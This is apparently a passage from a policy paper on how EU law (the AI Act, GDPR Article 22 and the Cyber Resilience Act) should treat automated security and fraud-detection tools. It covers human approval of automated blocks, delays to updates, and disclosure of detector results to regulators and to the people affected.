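The final Act gives users more duties than the draft did, including overseeing a high-risk system and keeping its logs. "Even in principle" is therefore too strong now, but the practical conclusion still holds because none of these duties has to be carried out between an alert and a block. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, and two people must normally confirm a match. Even if a substation agent were high-risk, it could still disconnect a machine without a person's prior approval.

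A general duty to have a person approve each action, however, would slow defenders. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,020 alerts a day. If an analyst spent two minutes on each, approvals would take 34 hours of work a day, which is more than four full-time analysts could do, and an attacker could finish before anyone reached the right alert. Lawmakers should require approval only for severe actions, such as wiping a server, and not for ordinary blocks.

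Article 22 of the GDPR is the existing rule that comes closest to requiring approval. Cormack points out in a post for Jisc that the article doesn't say the effect on a person has to be adverse, so an overly literal reading could forbid software from automatically protecting people against spam or ransomware. Cormack dismisses that reading because European courts interpret laws by their purpose. That argument is convincing for a spam filter, which helps the person whose mail it filters. It doesn't settle the case of a login tool, which protects an account's owner from intruders but harms the owner when it mistakenly locks them out. Giving locked-out owners a quick way to reach a human reviewer would deal with that case without delaying the lock.

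Testing can delay new versions, so the complaint about paperwork is stronger here. Under the CRA, a manufacturer whose product has passed an outside examination must get further approval for changes that may affect its compliance. These might include a new detection model, so a vendor could have to wait for an assessor while attackers were evading the old one. An AI law that required retesting after major updates could cause the same delay unless it let vendors release urgent changes in stages and complete the tests afterwards.

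However, CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that some delay is worth having. EU legislators accepted slower updates even in the CRA, which is a security law. They generally want security updates to install automatically, but they exempt products for professional networks from this, especially in industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations.

### Disclosure to regulators and to the public

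Giving a regulator a confidential file carries very different risks from publishing the same information on a web page. The secrecy argument overlooks this difference by treating every disclosure as help for attackers. The CRA will already require security vendors to document their products' design, risks and test results, and to show the file to authorities that ask for it. An outside assessor can publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees. If vendors can give regulators this much under security law, it is hard to see why similar documentation under an AI law would be more dangerous.

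A regulator's files can leak, and a collection of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. The EU's reporting rules reduce this risk by covering only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a company needn't report one that only its own researchers have found. The authority that receives a report can also delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, as ENISA explains. PHP's experience suggests that limited disclosure can work, but not perfectly. Large hosts received the patches early and most of the details stayed secret, but the identification numbers got out before the release.

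The same confidentiality may keep customers from ever learning that a detector did badly in an assessor's tests. This is a reason to publish at least the overall result.

Notices to individuals raise a different question, because the recipient may be the attacker. How much a notice helps an attacker depends on what it says and when it arrives. A person whose account is locked already knows that, so confirming it reveals nothing. A general reason, such as "login from an unfamiliar device", reveals little that an experienced thief wouldn't guess. The exact score, its threshold and the weight of each factor would help an attacker more, especially one who could see the result and try again at once, as the attacker in Canale's experiments did.

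Crenshaw's objection to disclosing fraud scores is therefore reasonable for exact scores, particularly if a fraudster can open many accounts and request an explanation for each. It doesn't justify withholding the fact that a fraud tool influenced a decision. A rule could let a bank give the general reason without the score, and only after checking the person's identity, while a human reviewer could still see everything.

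Sometimes even the fact that someone has been flagged has to stay secret for a while. An employer investigating a possible thief can't tell the suspect that an insider-threat tool raised an alert, and money-laundering laws often forbid banks from telling customers that the bank has reported a suspicion. The employer's need for secrecy normally ends when it confronts or dismisses the employee. A legislature could let employers delay the notice until then, and could require them to state whether they are still withholding anything, as Colorado already does for trade secrets.
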